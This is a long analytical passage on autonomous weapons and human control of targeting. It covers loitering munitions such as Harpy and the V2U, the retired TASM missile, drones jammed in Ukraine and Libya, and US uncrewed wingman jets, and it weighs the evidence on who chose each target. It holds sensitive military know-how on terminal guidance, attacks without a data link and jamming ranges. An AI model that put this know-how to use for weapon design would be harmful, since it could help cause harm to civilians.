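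Requiring human approval also makes a weapon vulnerable again to losing its link. The Harop brochure says the weapon "overcomes challenges in communication" because it is immune to satellite-navigation jamming. But that immunity only keeps Harop on course, and does not protect the data link that carries the picture to the operator.

### The missile US officers did not want to fire

The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, or TASM, searched for ships much as Harpy searches for radars. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, it entered service on American surface ships in 1982 and on submarines in 1983, with a range of several hundred miles and a 1,000-pound warhead. Its intended targets were Soviet ships over the horizon. According to the online reference page *Raytheon (General Dynamics) AGM/BGM/RGM/UGM-109 Tomahawk*, the crew fired the missile in the general direction of the target, and it began to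 weave from side to side some distance short of the target's expected position. As it weaved, it used a passive receiver to pick up enemy radar emissions and its own radar to lock on to a ship.

TASM could fly beyond the range of the launching ship's sensors, so a helicopter or patrol aircraft had to report the target's position first. The crew knew only where the target had been at the time of that report. Bryan McGrath, a retired officer who trained on the missile in the 1980s, told Scharre that the difficulty was a "lack of confidence in how the targeting picture would change" while the missile was in flight.

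A ship could move before the missile arrived, like the missile launcher last seen 30 minutes ago. TASM took about 27 minutes to fly 400 km at about 900 km/h. In that time, a warship moving at 55 km/h (30 knots) could be anywhere in a circle of about 1,900 square km. If the sighting was already half an hour old at launch, the circle grew to about 8,500 square km.

TASM could search that circle, but it could not reliably tell an enemy warship from a merchant vessel in its path. The wider it searched, the more likely it was to hit the wrong ship. Commanders might have accepted that risk in an all-out war with the Soviet navy. In anything less, a crew was unlikely to get permission to fire. McGrath called TASM "a weapon we just didn't want to fire", and the Navy retired it in 1994 without ever using it in combat.

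Other officers gave Scharre a slightly different reason, that the Navy never properly worked out how to use the missile. A crew with no idea where the Soviet ships were did not know where to fire it, while a crew with precise information could use an ordinary homing missile. Both accounts concern how little the crew knew about the area when they fired. These are recollections, though, and the collapse of the Soviet Union probably mattered too, since it removed the only enemy that had seemed to justify the risk.

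The shorter-range Harpoon missile had a simpler way to avoid targeting bystanders. In one mode, it flew a preset zigzag past any ships on the way with its seeker off, and began looking for a target only at a designated place. When Scharre asked McGrath what he would most want in a future missile, McGrath chose a data link over more autonomy.

### LRASM: one ship out of a group

The Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM) has a data link but does not depend on it for the whole flight. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, calls the missile semi-autonomous in *Long Range Anti-Ship Missile*. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Demonstration of new anti-ship missile nears end with $175 million contract* describes a flight test in which the missile received targeting updates over its link, switched to autonomous guidance, identified the target with its own sensors, checked it again on the final approach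 and hit it.

Scharre describes a video in which the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, illustrates how this should work in battle. A satellite finds a group of enemy ships, and a sailor launches missiles against a particular cruiser among them. The missiles then enter an area without communications or GPS. One missile detects five objects and narrows these to the three that lie where the cruiser could be. It compares each with the description it carries and selects one.

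Scharre concludes that LRASM does not choose its target, because the sailor chose the cruiser and the missile only has to recognise it. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, put LRASM among the weapons that make the "final target selections" themselves, within limits that people have set. Lockheed has also changed its own description, calling the missile "autonomous" until a critical New York Times article in November 2014, then "semiautonomous", and later using neither word.

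The missile carries out a human's choice if its stored description fits only the chosen cruiser. But if the description fits every cruiser of that class and there are two in the group, the software picks between them. Few commanders would mind if it picked the wrong one, because both ships are hostile. Hitting a merchant ship would be far worse, and a manufacturer's animation cannot show how often that would happen.

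The area LRASM may have to search also grows with its range. NAVAIR's *Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM)*, from the US Navy's aviation command, says the guidance can pinpoint a specific target from "less-precise" initial data. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Navy asks Lockheed Martin for artificial intelligence (AI) to double the range* (2025) gives the first version a range of 200 to 300 miles and the newest, the C-3, about 1,000 miles. At 900 km/h, a 1,000-mile flight takes about 1.8 hours, and without updates on the way, a 30-knot ship could by then be anywhere in 30,000 square km, roughly the area of Belgium. Quadrupling the range makes this area sixteen times larger, so the C-3 will need either a working link for most of its flight or much better target recognition. The Navy wants AI in the missile partly to improve recognition.

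### Why commanders tolerated some searches and not others

| Weapon | What the human knew at launch | How far it could search | What else might be there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | Enemy radars were probably in the area | 500 km of flight or more | Other radars, and people or buildings near the target |
| Harop | The area was worth searching; the operator sees the target later | Six to nine hours of flight | Civilian vehicles and buildings, which the operator may spot on video |
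| TASM | Where an enemy ship had been | A weaving search around the expected position | Merchant ships |
| LRASM | Which ship to attack, and where it was at the last update | The area the ship could have reached since then | Other warships and merchant ships |

Harpy and TASM had similar freedom to search for targets, yet several countries bought Harpy while American officers distrusted TASM. The best explanation is that Harpy's targets have a more distinctive signature, the feature by which a weapon recognises its target. An air-defence radar transmits on particular frequencies and in pulse patterns that few civilian objects use. But a large merchant ship and a warship may both appear to a simple radar seeker as just a strong echo from the sea.

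A distinctive signature and a small search area can partly make up for each other. Suppose that civilian objects which the weapon would mistake for its target are scattered at random. The chance that at least one is in the search area is:

P = 1 − e^(−ρA)

Here ρ is the number of such objects per square km and A is the area searched. With one object per 10,000 square km, a search of 8,000 square km has a 55 per cent chance of including at least one, and a search of 100 square km has a 1 per cent chance. To reduce the chance for the larger search to 1 per cent, the signature would have to be about 80 times rarer among civilian objects. Shipping and radars cluster along coasts and around cities and airports, so a planner would need local figures.

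Limits on time and area can replace live verification only while the planners' picture of the area stays accurate. If planners know that no merchant ship can reach a stretch of sea within the next half hour, a weapon that finishes within 20 minutes needs no live check for merchant ships. That knowledge is little help for a weapon that searches for nine hours. The 2023 US directive on autonomous weapons, which Scharre (2023) annotated, reflects this by requiring attacks to be complete within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions.

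Accounts differ on how Harpy uses its library of radar signatures, so it is unclear which radars it would attack, even when their signatures are distinctive. Scharre and Horowitz say it attacks radars that meet its criteria. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist and critic of autonomous weapons, wrote in the International Review of the Red Cross in 2012 that the software checks whether a signal is friendly and attacks if it is not. Under Sharkey's description, Harpy could destroy an unfamiliar weather radar that it would spare under Scharre and Horowitz's. Recognising a radar's model also may not show whose it is, as with the S-300s that Russia and Ukraine both inherited.

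The signature cannot explain every decision, because the United States also cancelled Tacit Rainbow, a loitering weapon that hunted radars as Harpy does. Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering munitions*, object to treating such weapons as reassuring examples. They argue that loitering munitions have set "problematic precedents" for human control, and want binding international rules.

### A radar beside a hospital

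Sharkey's main objection is that Harpy cannot tell whether a radar is on an anti-aircraft station or on the roof of a school. Harpy detects the radar's emission but has no information about the surroundings, such as a hospital next to the radar. A better library of signals would not help, because the seeker can identify the radar perfectly and still lack that information.

One reply is that older, widely accepted weapons have the same limitation. Michael Horowitz, who later oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, made this point in a 2026 interview with Jordan Schneider, *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. Once a pilot fires a radar-homing missile, he said, nobody supervises it, and "maybe that radar is on top of a hospital". In his view, responsibility remains with the people who decide to launch. He is right that the limitation is old. But a pilot firing HARM, a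 radar-homing missile, has a particular radar in mind and can ask what is next to it, while a crew launching Harpy does not know which radar the weapon will attack.

That difference also affects the stronger reply, that the commander must know the area before launch. Scharre and Horowitz explain that with long-range guided missiles, which may fly for hours, people judge the danger to civilians beforehand from the target's nature and location. Harpy has no single target location to judge, so the commander has to consider every place in the search area where a radar might be. *Identifying even more common ground*, a 2017 article on the international-law blog Völkerrechtsblog, accordingly concludes that using Harpy seems to require "very cautious" pre-programming.

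Some of this is practical, because hospitals and schools do not move and planners can list them. In principle, planners could forbid attacks within 500 metres of each one. That would rule out only 2 per cent of a rural search area of 8,000 square km with 200 sites, but nearly a third of a city district of 50 square km with 20 sites. The weapon would also have to work out the radar's position before it dived, not just the direction of the signal.

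A list does not cover a field hospital that opened yesterday, or families sheltering beside the radar. It also gives no way to weigh a valuable radar against a few people nearby, as the law may require. So the reply works well for a desert or a stretch of front that civilians have left, and for a few hours at most. In a city the commander cannot know enough in advance, and a weapon that senses only emissions cannot supply the missing information. Lawyers also disagree about whether approving a type of target is specific enough to count as aiming at a target. SIPRI (2023), the Stockholm peace research institute, says the meaning of "specific military objective" still needs clarifying for weapons that work from pre-programmed targets.

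Cost has also limited the use of these weapons. McGrath wanted to know that a target was in the area before he fired, even if the missile could search, "because the weapons cost money" and he might have to fight again the next day. A Harpy or a TASM that finds nothing is usually lost. Scharre points out that a drone can fly home with its weapons unused and search again another day. Commanders would therefore have much less reason to wait for good intelligence before sending out an armed drone.

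## Jammed drones in Libya and Ukraine: who chose the target

In Ukraine, drones lose their links to their operators every day. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study by Kateryna Bondar, describes portable Russian jammers that protect valuable equipment within 200 to 300 metres, and a belt of electronic warfare about 60 km wide along the border. Ukraine's own jammers often interfere with Ukrainian drones as well. Most of these drones are small, cheap and expendable, unlike the stealthy jets that planners had in mind in the 2010s, but their operators have had to decide many thousands of times what a cut-off aircraft may do.

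Usually a human picked the target and software only finished the attack. In a few cases the software reportedly picked the target, but the evidence for those is much weaker.

### A human marks the target and software steers

The typical strike drone in Ukraine is a first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot flies by watching video from its camera. The link is most likely to fail at the end of the flight, because the jammer sits close to the target. Even without a jammer, hills and buildings block the signal as the drone descends. Terminal guidance takes over for those last seconds. CSIS describes how it works in the VGI-9, one of the most widely used systems:

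1. The pilot flies towards the target area, watching the video and an on-screen reading of signal strength against noise.
2. If jamming begins to break up the link on the way, the pilot can switch on a cruise control that holds height, speed and direction until the drone has crossed the jammed area.
3. The pilot finds a target, checks it in an enlarged part of the picture and locks on to it.
4. The software steers the drone to that point. While the link lasts, the pilot can still nudge the drone to one side.

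The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells such a module, a camera and a small computer board, for $50 to $100. When the pilot flips a switch, a red square appears around the chosen truck. One algorithm follows the truck from frame to frame and another flies the drone, while a neural network keeps redrawing the truck's outline. If the truck drifts to the left of the picture, the drone turns left.

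The Molniya, a cheap Russian fixed-wing drone, follows a moving object that stands out from its background without trying to classify it as a truck or anything else, according to CSIS's 2026 study *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*. All target verification therefore has to happen before the pilot locks on.

The pilot's check of the target is still fairly recent when the drone hits. If the pilot locks on from 1 km away and the drone flies at 100 km/h, it arrives 36 seconds later, after spending the last 11 seconds within a jammer's 300-metre range. Someone could walk 50 metres in those 36 seconds and end up beside the target, and nobody can stop the drone once the link is lost. But a commander who sends a drone after a launcher last seen 30 minutes earlier is relying on a check 50 times older.

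The Switchblade 600, a loitering munition made by the American company AeroVironment, divided the work in much the same way. Just Security reports that earlier versions could pursue a selected target after losing the link, but that human operators did most of the flying and gave up control only at the final dive.

In Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, Ukraine used quadcopters to attack airfields deep inside Russia. Operators selected the final targets on their screens. If a drone then lost its signal, its software could correct the flight path and set off the charge on impact. According to Just Security, the software could also identify and prioritise targets, so it had some of the abilities it would need to choose them by itself. The operation's success is weak evidence of how the same software would perform in a town, because planners can study an airfield for weeks beforehand and parked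 military aircraft have few civilian objects around them.

### What the success rates measure

According to CSIS, autonomous navigation in the last part of the flight raises the share of successful strikes from about 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. Bondar got these numbers from interviews rather than a trial, and people from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed on them.

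In the same study, front-line operators put the success rate without the software at 10 to 15 per cent for most cheap FPV missions and 30 to 50 per cent for highly skilled pilots. So the software roughly doubles a highly skilled pilot's success rate and multiplies an ordinary pilot's by five or six.

One can check the figures against the number of drones that units use. If each drone has a chance p of success, a unit needs on average 1/p drones to hit a target:

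- at 15 per cent, 1 / 0.15 ≈ 6.7 drones
- at 75 per cent, 1 / 0.75 ≈ 1.3 drones

CSIS reports that units with the software often need one or two drones per target, down from eight or nine. Needing eight or nine implies a success rate of about 12 per cent, so the figures are consistent, although the same people may have supplied both.

The improvement may be somewhat smaller than it looks. Some interviewees sell these systems, and units may save guided drones for their better opportunities. Operators also count a strike within a "reasonable radius" as a hit, even though it may damage a tank without destroying it.

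Even so, the improvement is probably large, and it bears directly on the case for autonomy because these drones got through jamming while a human still chose every target. The success rate doesn't measure whether the pilot marked the right target, so a drone that follows a civilian van to impact counts as a success.

Terminal guidance has spread quickly. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about half a per cent of the nearly two million it built that year. CSIS found that by 2026 every mass-produced version of the Molniya drone had basic guidance software. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025. Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026), a summary of New York Times reporting, describes drones on both sides that sometimes carry out the final seconds of an attack on their own.

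Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a drone chose its own target. The Russian manufacturer ZALA Aero says its Lancet loitering munition has hit fast Ukrainian naval drones. One Lancet operator said that a software feature called "Ira" "takes over and does the job" in the final approach. But Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of the naval strikes told CSIS that the flight path looked more like a human pilot's. If experts with video of an attack disagree about who was steering, outsiders will find it even harder to establish who chose the target.

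### Libya in 2020: two sentences in a UN report

In 2020 the forces of Libya's UN-recognised government, with Turkish support, drove the troops of General Khalifa Haftar back from Tripoli. *Letter dated 8 March 2021 from the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021), a report to the UN Security Council, made the Kargu-2 famous. The Kargu-2 is a small loitering munition made by the Turkish company STM.

The claim rests on two sentences, both reproduced in the ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. In the first, the experts wrote that supply convoys and Haftar's retreating soldiers were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by uncrewed combat aircraft or by "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", along with other loitering munitions. In the second, they wrote that the autonomous systems were programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity" to an operator,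 and called this a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

The experts made a weaker claim than many readers thought, who took this as the first report of a machine that had chosen to kill people. The first sentence contains an "or", so the attackers may have been ordinary remotely piloted drones. The second sentence describes how the munitions were set up rather than any particular attack. Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) points out that the experts also did not state with certainty that the systems had killed anyone. According to Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021), the report implies that they probably had.

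A munition without a link can attack without searching for a target. It could fly to coordinates that someone entered, or follow an object that an operator marked before the signal dropped. Only the word "find" suggests that the Kargu-2 looked for its own targets.

The report is also weak evidence that jamming forces militaries to use autonomous weapons. The jamming the experts describe in the same passage neutralised the drones of Haftar's forces, the side the Kargu-2 was used against. The experts do not say there that the Kargu-2's operators had lost their links to it.

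STM disputes the whole account, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. Just Security reports that the company says a human operator fully carries out the Kargu's precision strikes. Yet The Independent reported that STM had described the Kargu as using machine learning to classify objects and to "select and engage targets". Both descriptions can be true if the software proposes a target and the operator approves it. But STM has reasons to describe its software differently when advertising it to buyers than when answering a UN report about it.

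### V2U: what a missing modem proves

In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence directorate, HUR, published its findings on the V2U, a Russian loitering munition with a warhead of about 3 kg. According to HUR, the drone's key feature is its ability to "autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence" (quoted in Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*).

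HUR's investigators had taken captured drones apart and found a camera, a storage drive and an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer powerful enough to run image-recognition software in flight. They said the drone's single GPS module "probably" meant that the Russians no longer relied on satellite navigation, according to *The GUR showed off a new Russian V2U drone with AI*, a Ukrainian news report (GUR is another spelling of HUR). HUR did not hedge its claim about target selection, although that is harder to infer from parts. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* adds the condition that the drone's models must have been trained effectively.

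The early V2U also had a data link. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) reports that it carried a router with a SIM card from a Ukrainian mobile provider, which let a pilot fly it by hand over the phone network.

The best-known V2U attack took place in May 2025, when seven of the drones struck the village of Velykyi Burluk in the Kharkiv region. Serhii Beskrestnov, a drone specialist who works closely with the Ukrainian military, said the drones had apparently detected vehicles near a parcel depot and people at a market, and selected them as targets. The drones formed a circle before they dived, and he thought they identified one another by colours painted on their wings.

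John Hardie, who wrote the Long War Journal article, offered two explanations, assuming that the targets were civilian and that the drones had identified them on their own. The software may have been unable to tell civilian targets from military ones, or the Russians may have programmed it to attack civilian vehicles because soldiers on both sides use them. A third possibility is that a human chose the targets over the phone network. CSIS treats the incident as a case of autonomous target selection, but reports that V2Us recovered in June and July 2025, after the attack, still had modems.

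The evidence from later that year is better. V2U drones that the Ukrainians intercepted in October and November had no modem or other means of communicating with an operator, so nobody could have picked their targets in flight. Someone could still have loaded coordinates before launch, as crews do with a cruise missile. But the drones reportedly ran YOLOv5, an open-source neural network that detects objects in images. A drone that only flew to coordinates would have little need for it, except perhaps to correct its aim in the last few metres. CSIS's conclusion that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system is fair.

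CSIS also says the software detects vehicles and human activity by contrast, shape and motion, without classifying them. If so, the V2U cannot reliably identify even the kind of object it has found.

In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, also from 2026, Bondar and Matt Mande write that no one has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", yet they call the V2U fully autonomous. This is partly a matter of definition. They use "end-to-end" to mean that a system takes a goal and works out everything else, including its route. The Pentagon's definition of autonomy covers only selecting and engaging targets, so a much cruder machine can meet it.

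### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Kramer investigated the attack for The New York Times in August, in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), these are the first civilian deaths that Ukraine has attributed to a drone with an AI targeting system.

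Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the physical evidence. The drones were Molniyas with cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. About six flew together, and none transmitted a radio signal. Investigators found Jetson Orin computers in the wreckage. These cost a few hundred dollars, and Nvidia does not sell them in Russia, but *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) notes that resellers do. Ukrainian officials said the computer from the drone that hit the city was unencrypted, so experts could read the terrain images it used to navigate and code that showed which kinds of target it was trained to recognise and attack.

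From this the investigators reconstructed a two-stage attack. An operator programs the drone to fly to a place such as a petrol station. As it gets close, the software searches for a type of object it has been trained to recognise, such as a propane tank, and steers the drone into it. The investigators believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026).

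This evidence is far better than anything public about Libya because the investigators had hardware and code to examine, but it comes from one side in the war. Reporters saw and photographed the computers in two other drones, but the New York Times article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people.

The software also played a smaller part in these deaths than the headlines suggest. A human chose the petrol station, and the software did not select the people who died. CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026) reports that the drone hit a wall and exploded before it reached its target, scattering fragments. If the station was not a lawful target, the worst decision in the attack was the human one, and a human pilot with a perfect link could have made it too. But because the drone had no antenna, no one had a chance to see people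 running near the pumps and call off the attack.

The drone's classification under the US categories depends largely on whether the tanks at one named station count as a specific target group. A drone that can search only around one building has far less freedom in choosing targets than one that patrols a district, even if both run the same software.

Other recent reports are weaker. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) discusses an unconfirmed claim that Ukrainian drones in a "Terminator mode" killed Russian soldiers near Chasiv Yar around the middle of 2024. If the claim is true, Ukraine did this well before the V2U appeared at the front. Meduza reports that Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has said its forces are testing systems in Crimea that select their own targets. No deaths from those tests have come to light. Firstpost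 relays a 2025 Wall Street Journal account of three Ukrainian drones whose software jointly chose when to strike a Russian position, though the drones were already on their way to that position.

Both governments have reasons to exaggerate. Russian military sources say that Ukrainian drones now steer towards faces and body heat, but *Russia Claims Ukraine Is Using AI Drones That Lock Onto Faces* (Litnarovych) describes this claim as unverified. In September 2026 Beskrestnov, by then an adviser to President Zelensky, said that Russia had overtaken Ukraine and that Russian software could recognise a soldier by his weapon. His warning could help Ukraine's drone programme win money. It also suited the Russian state outlet RT, whose article *«Такие технологии Россия применяет давно»* (Скубей, 2026) presented it as a Ukrainian admission that the country had fallen behind.

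| Case | Could a human have chosen the target in flight? | What would settle who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Kargu-2, Libya, 2020 | Yes, as far as anyone has shown | The munition's settings and video from one identified attack, or testimony from its crew |
| V2U, Velykyi Burluk, May 2025 | Yes, if these drones had modems like those recovered soon after | Phone-network records for the drones' SIM cards during the attack |
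| V2U, late 2025 | No, if the inspected drones are typical | Mission files that show whether the crew entered a point or an area to search |
| Molniya, Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | No, according to Ukrainian investigators | Independent inspection of the code and the mission file from the drone that exploded |
| "Terminator mode", Chasiv Yar, 2024 | Unknown | Confirmation from the unit, with recordings of the flight |

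### A cable that nobody can jam

Both armies also avoid jamming without recognition software by flying drones that unroll a thin optical fibre behind them. The pilot's orders and the video travel along the fibre as light, so radio jammers cannot affect the link and hills do not block it. The pilot keeps a clear picture until impact and can call off the attack in the last second, which is not possible with terminal guidance once the radio link is lost.

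Optical fibre adds weight, and CSIS notes that long cables reduce a drone's payload and endurance. Bare fibre about a quarter of a millimetre thick weighs roughly 70 grams per km, not counting the spool. A 20 km length weighs 1.4 kg, which a large FPV drone can carry. Covering the Molniya-2's full range of 80 km would take 5.6 kg of fibre, nearly twice the weight of the V2U's warhead.

The cable also restricts how the drone can move. It lies along the drone's path, where trees and power lines can snag it and vehicles can break it. A drone that circles in search of a target may tangle or cut its own cable. CSIS argues that the Molniya's guidance software gives similar protection against jamming without these drawbacks. But the pilot still needs a working radio link to fly the Molniya within sight of the target before locking on.

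The weight of a fibre-optic cable would matter less to a large combat jet, but distance would be a serious problem. Light in good fibre weakens by about 0.2 dB per km. After 100 km it is 100 times weaker, which equipment can handle. After 500 km it is 10 billion times weaker, too faint to carry video without amplifiers along the way. A hair-thin cable of that length would also soon break on a battlefield.

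Within a few tens of kilometres of the pilot, armies can deal with jamming without letting software choose targets. They can control the drone through a cable, or have a human mark the target and let software steer the drone for the final approach. The argument for autonomy is stronger at longer ranges, where a cable is impractical.

Even under heavy jamming, Ukraine has sometimes kept people involved. In 2024 its forces launched a V-BAT, a surveillance drone made by the American company Shield AI, from 40 km behind the front and flew it another 95 km into contested territory. The drone found a battery of Buk surface-to-air missiles and sent back the coordinates, people decided to attack, and a rocket launcher destroyed the target. Advocates say an aircraft needs authority to attack alone for this very task, hunting mobile air defences in a heavily jammed war. CSIS got its account of the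 mission from Shield AI, whose engineers were supporting it, and one success doesn't show how often this approach would work.

Ukraine's Lyutyi drone attacks oil refineries, in one case more than 1,250 km away. In 2025 CSIS described its final approach as mainly manual, though Ukrainian officials would not say how operators stayed in contact with the drone. Refineries do not move, so planners can check them in advance. One operator said he receives a plan of 15 to 20 pages for each mission.

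Armies want drones that choose for themselves to save manpower as well as to overcome jamming. Bondar and Mande write that a single FPV strike can occupy three to six people, including a pilot, a sensor operator, an engineer and a commander. Ukraine is badly outnumbered, and CSIS describes replacing soldiers with machines as the Ukrainian military's central goal. A fibre-optic cable protects a drone's link from jamming, but the drone still needs a pilot. Pressure for more autonomous drones would therefore continue even if radio links could not be jammed.

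### How following a target turns into searching for one

A drone that follows a marked object attacks a target someone has already chosen, while one that searches attacks whatever matches a description. Wood and colleagues, who object to lumping military systems together as "AI", distinguish guidance that finishes an attack after a lost link from systems that stay autonomous throughout an engagement. AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian study of Russian long-range weapons, treats lock-on after a lost link as established, but cites Ukrainian intelligence for reports of weapons that search for and choose targets.

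The two methods use much the same camera and computer, and the line between them can blur gradually, starting when the software proposes targets. The ZIR, a Ukrainian add-on module, detects and locks on to objects from 1 km away, and its categories include infantry, tanks, minivans and civilian cars. A Ukrainian operator told Мартищенко, in *«Знайшов*, that at that distance "you may not even see the target" while the AI detects it and puts a square around it. The pilot still gives the order, but if he cannot make out what is in the square, he is approving the software's judgement without verifying the target himself.

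Software can also end up choosing the target in the middle of an attack. Suppose a pilot marks a truck, the link drops, and the truck passes behind some trees. When a truck comes out on the other side, the software has to work out whether it is the same one. If the marked truck was moving at 50 km/h and was out of sight for ten seconds, it is within about 140 metres of where it vanished, an area of 0.06 square km that may well contain no other truck. After two minutes it could be anywhere in nearly 9 square km. Software still looking by then is searching for any truck that fits, whatever its makers call the function. A commander could prevent this by requiring the drone to abandon its attack if it loses sight of the target for more than a few seconds.

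Some companies plan to have drones attack without any contact with a pilot. The Fourth Law hopes that pilots will eventually only launch the drone and give it a point on the map, and the drone will fly there, drop its bomb and return in radio silence. ZIR's makers describe missions in which a drone finds and attacks targets within a set zone without communication.

The Molniya drone may already have begun choosing its own targets. In the version that CSIS described in April 2026, an operator marked the target and the software followed it. According to the Ukrainian account, the Molniyas that attacked Zaporizhzhia three months later had the same kind of cheap airframe and a camera, but no antenna, and their software was trained to recognise certain kinds of target.

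## The US Air Force's uncrewed wingmen: keeping the human within radio range

A fibre-optic cable can keep a pilot in control of a small drone a few tens of kilometres away, but it is impractical for the uncrewed jets that the US Air Force wants to send much farther forward. The Air Force plans to bring the controller closer instead. Its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme will give a fighter pilot several of these jets as wingmen, commanded over a short radio link that an enemy will find harder to jam than a link to a distant ground station.

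The first CCAs will mainly fight other aircraft, according to *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* (Trevithick, 2026). Pilots fire long-range missiles at aircraft too far away to see, so there is usually no photograph to check. Verifying the target then depends on radio and radar evidence, some of which reaches a drone only over its link.

### How much a nearby pilot helps

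A drone's radio link is harder to jam when its controller is closer. At the same effective power, a signal from a pilot 20 km away arrives 225 times stronger than one from 300 km away. Suppose again that the link tolerates jamming 1,000 times stronger than the signal. A jammer with the same effective power as the controller could break the 300 km link from 9.5 km away, but would have to come within about 630 metres to break the 20 km link, which is impossible from the ground if the drone is flying at 10,000 metres.

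But a ground jammer can be far more powerful than a fighter's radio. If its effective power is 1,000 times greater, the link fails whenever the drone is closer to the jammer than to the pilot. With 100 km between pilot and jammer, the drone can go 50 km ahead before it loses contact. Directional antennas would extend that distance. The pilot could also follow the drone, but one reason to send drones ahead is to keep the pilot out of range of enemy missiles. The fighter's transmissions may reveal its position, and shooting it down would cut off all its drones at once.

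The pilot doesn't need to steer the drones, which makes the radio link easier to maintain. *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that in early October 2026 an F-22 pilot gave "high-level tactical directives" to a single CCA, and its software worked out how to carry them out. Short orders like these are much harder to jam than live video, so software that flies the aircraft can make it easier for a human to keep control of its weapons.

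### Missiles fired at targets that existed only as data

In June 2026 the Air Force ordered two designs into production, the FQ-42 Vengeance from General Atomics and the FQ-44 Fury from Anduril. The prototypes are designated YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A. The Air Force secretary, Troy Meink, said the service aimed to buy more than 150 by the end of the decade (DefenseScoop, *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics*, 2026). Trevithick's *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (2026) reports that the current plan is for at least 500 by 2032, with the first entering service around the end of the decade.

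An Air Force colonel said the drones had met their goal of costing a third as much as an F-35A fighter, according to Breaking Defense's *In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone* (2026). An F-35A costs about $83 million, so each drone should cost roughly $28 million. At that price, the drones are cheap enough to risk where a commander would hesitate to send a pilot, but far too expensive to use up on every mission, as Ukraine does with its FPV drones.

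Both types fired an AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile, in 2026. The Fury fired first, in a test the Air Force announced in July. Anduril told Breaking Defense that the drone took off from Edwards Air Force Base in California, its software received a target track (a running record of an aircraft's position, speed and course), an operator ordered it to attack, and it fired. The target was "digital", meaning a simulated aircraft. Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026) adds that the missile was inert.

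Anduril did not name the operator or give a location. The operator was probably not in a fighter. D'Urso describes the F-22 flight in October as the first time an F-22 controlled a CCA, and crewed fighters that had flown alongside the drones during the summer had not controlled them. Anduril called the test a "beyond-line-of-sight strike", which may mean the orders travelled through a satellite or a relay. If so, the test used the kind of long link that a nearby pilot is supposed to make unnecessary.

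*YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that the Vengeance fired its missile in November from an internal weapons bay, also at a digital target, over the naval air station range at China Lake. DefenseScoop's account does not identify who ordered the shot. The Air Force had earlier flown the aircraft with inert weapons to check, among other things, that it carried out operators' commands precisely, according to a release quoted in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026).

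Turkey and Australia had already fired at real aircraft in December 2025. A Turkish Kizilelma drone launched two missiles, one of them at a physical target drone, and an Australian MQ-28 Ghost Bat hit a jet-powered target drone with an AIM-120. These shots tested more of the attack than the American ones, because a missile had to find a physical aircraft. None of the four tests is evidence that a drone can tell an enemy from a friend or an airliner, because programmers define a digital target in advance and the people running a range test know which aircraft is the target.

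The July missile test apparently had no fighter pilot in command. A fighter pilot was in command during the October flight, but the combat tasks were only simulated. Both types of drone are due to join their first large exercise, Emerald Flag, in December, according to *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick, 2026). The Air Force told DefenseScoop that it would not discuss its test plans in advance and would give only limited details afterwards. An exercise with many aircraft could show how pilots manage a mix of friendly and hostile tracks, which the missile shots did not.

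### Identifying an aircraft that nobody can see

An AIM-120 can hit an aircraft tens of kilometres away. A 15-metre fighter at 80 km looks as small as a 2-millimetre bead seen from 10 metres, so pilots have to identify it by means other than sight.

The quickest check is a friend-or-foe system, which sends a coded radio signal that prompts a coded reply from the transponder on a friendly military aircraft. Airliners carry civil transponders, which reply to a different signal with an identifying number. A valid military reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because a friendly aircraft's transponder may be damaged, switched off or loaded with an out-of-date code.

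Radar can also reveal what type of aircraft it is looking at. The spinning blades at the front of a jet engine chop up the radar echo at a rate of

f = N × n

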